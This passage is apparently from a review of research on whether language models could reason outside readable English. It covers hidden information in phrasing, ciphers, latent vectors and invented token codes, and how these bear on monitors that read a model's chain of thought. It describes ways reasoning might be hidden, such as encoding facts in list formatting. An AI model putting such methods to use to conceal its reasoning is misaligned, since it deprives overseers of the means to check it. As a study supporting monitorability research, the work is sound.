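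OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. A model can carry out a plan on these tasks without writing it down, but it has to write out more of its reasoning on harder tasks, which gives a monitor more to read.

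## Reasoning outside natural language

DeepSeek's ablation compared text in one language with text that mixed in some words from another. Both were ordinary human language, so the small drop in accuracy is weak evidence of how well a model could reason in something very different. A model might hide information in its choice of phrasing, write in a code, or pass numbers from one step to the next without writing words. If one of these methods worked much better than English, the ablation would not have shown it, because neither run is known to have used any of them. DeepSeek's reward also wouldn't discourage reasoning without words, since a model that did nearly all its reasoning in numbers and then wrote one English sentence would score 1.0 for language consistency.

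### Training on paraphrased reasoning

If a model's exact wording carries hidden information, paraphrasing its reasoning should make the reasoning less useful. For example, a model could use a numbered list to record one fact and a bulleted list to record another, then use the type of list later to recover the fact.

Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* tested whether an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on information hidden in the wording of its chains of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics problems in a more standard style. Anthropic then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7's base model on the rewritten chains and another on the originals. The two copies had very similar accuracy on MATH, and Anthropic concluded that hidden information did not play a significant role.

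Training on the paraphrases gave the model a chance to adapt to them. Paraphrasing an already trained model's reasoning as it writes would be a harsher test because the model would not have had that chance, just as blocking a language is harsher than training without it. In an exploratory run, asking the model to divide its reasoning into blocks lowered its accuracy by 7% before any paraphrasing.

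In his study of illegible reasoning, Jose puts the loss from training on paraphrases at about 3–4%. The loss in the main experiment seems to have been smaller. In the forum discussion of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, someone who is evidently the experimenter estimates that hidden information contributes at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, five times the measured gap, so the gap was about 1.4 points. With 1,500 samples per model, chance could explain a difference of this size. Jose's figure may come from one of the variants, since paraphrasing the reasoning in separate chunks lowered accuracy more, especially in small models.

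The factor of five assumes that paraphrasing destroyed at least 20% of the hidden information. If it destroyed a fraction $f$ and accuracy fell by $d$, a proportional estimate of the hidden information's total contribution to accuracy is $d/f$, or 1.4/0.2 = 7 points. That is small compared with the gain of more than 50 points from reasoning. But the estimate is sensitive to the measured gap, and it rises to 15–20 points if Jose's figures are percentage points.

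One commenter objected that a paraphraser might preserve a hidden pattern in another form. For example, if it consistently swapped numbered and bulleted lists, the choice of list type would still carry the same information. The experimenter replied that the paraphrases had standardised much of the formatting and varied some of it at random, which should have broken many such patterns. Paraphrasing is less likely to remove private meanings like those o3 gave to "watchers", because a paraphraser could keep the word.

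Some of the loss may also arise because a paraphrase in a less familiar style is harder to learn from, whether or not the original contained hidden information. *Shape of Thought* reports that paraphrasing human-written solutions into a style closer to a model's own made them better training material.

Anthropic also trained a model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. This gave the model much more computation but no written reasoning, and it performed poorly. Claude's performance apparently depended on the content of its reasoning, but a plain English version worked almost as well as the original.

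### Reasoning in ciphers

A model would have to learn a private code before the code could raise its accuracy. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to solve mathematics problems while reasoning in one of 28 ciphers. Accuracy often fell significantly, even when the models could accurately translate the cipher into English. Leading models reasoned well in familiar ciphers such as rot13, which shifts each letter by 13 places, but struggled with obscure ones.

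Models reasoned better in ciphers that were more common in their original training data, and extra fine-tuning examples improved their reasoning in ciphers only slowly. A newly invented code would not appear in that data. Early attempts to reason in it would probably fail more often than attempts in English, so reinforcement learning would make the code rarer before the model had practised it enough to benefit.

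The ciphers are an imperfect substitute for a code that a model might develop, because they disguise English without making it more efficient. There would be no reason for a model's own code to persist unless it helped. The results of Guo and colleagues are therefore better evidence that a new code is hard to learn than that it would be useless once learned.

### Passing vectors instead of words

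A language model represents information internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Normally it turns its final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and starts the next step from that token. In latent reasoning, it passes a vector to the next step instead and writes words only later.

The main argument for reasoning in vectors instead of text is that a vector can hold much more information than a word. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, a forum essay, estimates that turning vectors into text compresses the information by more than 1,000 to 1. A rough calculation is consistent with this estimate. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much.

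This ratio greatly overstates the likely benefit. Much of a vector's capacity may hold nothing useful for the problem. A standard model also keeps internal vectors from earlier words and uses them to compute later ones, so most of the information isn't lost when it picks a word. The main restriction is that the last layer's results can reach the first layer, where the model starts computing the next word, only through the chosen word. Passing the whole vector removes that restriction. It also lets the model keep several possible reasoning steps open, whereas a word often commits it to one.

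In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with a method called Coconut. They first trained GPT-2, a small model that was already old, on written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with vectors, then the first two, and so on until no written reasoning was left. The table compares accuracy on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems used in earlier experiments, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require searching through chains of linked facts.

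| GPT-2 training method | GSM8K accuracy (%) | ProsQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same gradual training, fixed pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same gradual training, written steps removed without replacement | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Vectors from the start, no gradual training | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |

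Gradual training, rather than leaving language, produced almost all of Coconut's nearly 20-point lead on ProsQA. The model did nearly as well when the written steps were replaced with identical pause tokens or removed entirely.

The vectors did help on GSM8K, where they beat pause tokens by 10 points. Written reasoning was still 8.8 points better than Coconut, but it used an average of 25.0 tokens to Coconut's 8.2. Each vector requires one pass through the model, as each written token does, so Coconut used less compute. The researchers also trained text models to skip some of their early steps, but these models quickly lost accuracy, and Coconut did better at similar lengths. For GPT-2, vectors were a better choice than full written reasoning only when compute was tightly limited.

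Coconut also needed text to learn from. When it was trained without gradually replacing written solutions, it did no better than a model trained to answer immediately. Most later methods also depend on text. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes earlier latent methods as learning from a teacher that reasons in text. Existing methods typically use only about 10 latent tokens, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), while R1-Zero wrote thousands of ordinary ones. Latent reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens remains largely untested.

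### Reinforcement learning with mixtures of words

The closest comparison to ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*. Their method needs no written solutions. Instead of choosing one token, the model passes forward a weighted mixture of all of them:

$$\tilde h_t = \sum_i p_i e_i + \text{noise}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $e_i$ is the vector that represents it. The noise makes the attempts differ, so reinforcement learning can favor the better ones. "Soft" training uses real mixtures of token vectors, while "fuzzy" training makes the most likely token dominate, so the input is close to an ordinary token plus noise.

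All the methods had the same number of training steps and the same limits on reasoning length. The table shows MATH-500 results for two 3-billion-parameter models trained on MATH. Whatever the training method, the models reasoned in ordinary tokens during the test. The last column gives the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model and training | Accuracy, most likely output (%) | Solved within 32 attempts (%) |
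|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.0 | 82.0 |
| Llama, ordinary tokens | 49.1 | 78.7 |
| Llama, fuzzy | 48.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama, soft | 44.5 | 82.2 |
| Qwen, before training | 29.0 | 81.0 |
| Qwen, ordinary tokens | 59.0 | 83.6 |
| Qwen, fuzzy | 58.1 | 84.4 |
| Qwen, soft | 54.7 | 84.4 |

Butt and colleagues describe single-attempt accuracy as statistically similar in most of their comparisons, but in these two comparisons soft training was more than 4 points behind ordinary training. Soft and fuzzy training did better over 32 attempts, but the untrained Llama model could already solve 82% of the problems in that many attempts. For Llama, the new methods mainly preserved a variety of solutions that ordinary training reduced.

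Models trained on mixtures generally did best when they reasoned in ordinary words during the test. Even after 4,000 training steps with mixtures, they gained nothing from continuing to use them. This is fairly direct evidence that the pressure to leave language was weak in these runs. However, the runs were small. Each produced 256,000 outputs, about 5% of R1-Zero's total, and limited reasoning to 512 tokens or fewer.

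Mixtures don't necessarily make reasoning shorter either. A step that can hold more information shortens reasoning only if the model learns to do more with it. In *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which trained the 1.5B model distilled from R1, reasoning with mixtures took an average of 6,517 tokens over five mathematics tests, compared with 5,298 for the same model after ordinary GRPO.

### The token cost of readable reasoning

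A better way to reason might save tokens without raising accuracy. Suppose a model can solve a problem in 1,600 words of English or 150 symbols of a private code, and is equally likely to be right either way. If only correct answers are rewarded, both methods earn the same reward on average, and an ablation that measures only accuracy would show no loss from staying in English. But the English solution costs the developer more to generate and keeps the user waiting longer. Shorter reasoning could also speed up reinforcement learning, because the model could make more attempts with the same compute.

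If the output limit cuts off long English solutions, a model that reasons in a shorter code can finish more problems, which raises its accuracy. A length penalty similarly favors the shorter code by giving shorter solutions a higher reward.

IBM researchers measured such a saving in *Thinking Without Words*. They added 64 meaningless tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained it to reason with sequences of up to 128 of them. At first the tokens were random. The researchers placed them between a written solution and its answer, and blocked the model from using the written solution directly when it produced the answer. Any help from the solution had to pass through the new tokens. They then trained the model to generate the tokens from the question alone, repeated both steps three times, and finished with GRPO. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the average number of tokens per problem,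 including the final response, in brackets:

| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | GPQA Diamond accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4 (1,205) | 44.9 (767) | 23.3 (3,981) |
| Written reasoning, fine-tuning and GRPO | 92.6 (1,671) | 51.5 (1,382) | 25.6 (9,343) |
| New tokens, all training stages | 90.8 (144) | 50.5 (174) | 24.4 (3,438) |
| New tokens, GRPO only | 82.0 (118) | 41.9 (142) | 18.9 (2,849) |

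On MATH-500, the new tokens shortened the reasoning by a factor of 11.6 and lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. Accuracy differed by about two questions on GPQA and less than one on AIME. This is the strongest evidence here that readable reasoning could be much longer than necessary, which accuracy scores don't measure.

Much of that saving doesn't require a new code, though. The researchers also tested a method that gradually removes written steps until the model solves problems without them. It reached 88.6% on MATH-500 with 169 tokens. The model using the new code reached 88.0% with 173 tokens before GRPO and 90.8% with 144 after it. The gradual-removal model had no GRPO stage, so the code's contribution is uncertain and could be small.

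Shuffling the new tokens lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, roughly the original model's level, so the model was using their order and not just the extra computation. The code nearly matched one form of written reasoning, but the researchers turned off Qwen3's built-in thinking mode for all these tests, so the experiment doesn't show that the code could match the model's best written reasoning.

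#### When fewer tokens are worth lower accuracy

These figures give a price at which the code becomes worthwhile. Let $c$ be the reward a model loses for each token it writes. The code then earns more than written reasoning on MATH-500 if

$$c > \frac{0.926 - 0.908}{1{,}671 - 144} \approx 0.000012$$

On MATH-500, that is a loss of about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy for every 1,000 tokens saved. The loss is about 0.8 points on GPQA and 0.2 on AIME, where the code saved nearly 6,000 tokens per problem. The length budgets in the SPAR experiments usually subtracted 0.002 per token, about 170 times the accuracy lost per token on MATH-500. Even a mild length penalty could therefore favour a code like this one over ordinary written reasoning.

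But a length penalty can favour the code only once the model has learned it. When Qwen3-8B was given the new tokens and trained with GRPO alone, its accuracy fell slightly on MATH-500 and more on the other tests. The SPAR models didn't develop a denser language either, even under much stronger pressure to be brief. The token saving therefore mainly gives developers a reason to design a different way of reasoning, and is much less likely to make a model drift into one during ordinary training.

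Latent methods can also make training less efficient. A standard model can process every word of a written solution in parallel during fine-tuning. In Coconut, each vector depends on the one before it, so the model has to compute them one at a time, which Hao and colleagues list as a problem. The mixtures used by Butt and colleagues add very little computation, but in their experiments the final model reasoned in ordinary words, and its reasoning was no shorter.

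### Longer training and new architectures

Researchers disagree about whether models will gain more from reasoning outside natural language as they improve. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares a chain of thought with a human language. Old English lost most of its word endings as speakers took shortcuts, but the need for listeners to understand each generation's changes limited how fast the language could change. The essay argues that a chain of thought has no listeners who need to understand it, so pressure for efficiency should make it drift from English much faster.

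The analogy leaves out that the model itself has to continue from what it has written, which it learned to do mostly from human text. The cipher results suggest that this is a serious constraint, since models reason badly even in codes they can translate. GRPO alone also failed to teach the new tokens, which suggests the same thing. Human language is a strong starting point, and a model that moves slightly away from it may get worse before it improves.

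The essay also notes that OpenAI's models became progressively more legible after o3, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and takes this as a sign of deliberate correction. The trend doesn't show how much performance, if any, OpenAI gave up to achieve it.

A good starting point may matter less with more training. Fine-tuning improved reasoning in ciphers, though slowly. *Thinking Without Words* attributes the failure of GRPO alone to too little data and compute for learning the new tokens. Once the model had learned them from written solutions, GRPO raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 88.0% to 90.8%. Getting started seems to be the hardest part, and a developer can deliberately train a model past that stage. An ablation that starts from ordinary English would not measure any gains the model made after it.

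The IBM results don't show the accuracy advantage of written reasoning shrinking as models grow, though three models are too few to reveal a trend. On MATH-500 the advantage was 1.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.8 for Qwen3-8B. In Granite, a 3-billion-parameter model from another family, the new tokens were 0.6 points ahead. In Anthropic's experiment, chunked paraphrases hurt small models most, so a larger model may depend less on exact wording. If so, requiring plain English would reduce its accuracy less, but the English reasoning would be no shorter.

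New architectures could change the comparison by moving some of the reasoning out of the text. A looped model runs its internal vectors through the same layers more than once before it writes each token. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found that one extra loop worked best, and that combining loops with written reasoning improved performance by more than the sum of their separate gains. It suggests that written reasoning breaks a problem into steps while the loop improves the work within each step.

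If this holds for other models, unreadable computation may make written reasoning more useful instead of replacing it. The text could stay in perfect English while the model did more of its computation in the loops between words. A language reward would then barely reduce accuracy, because it wouldn't affect the loops. To measure what a developer gives up by keeping more of the reasoning in the text, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without the loops at equal compute.
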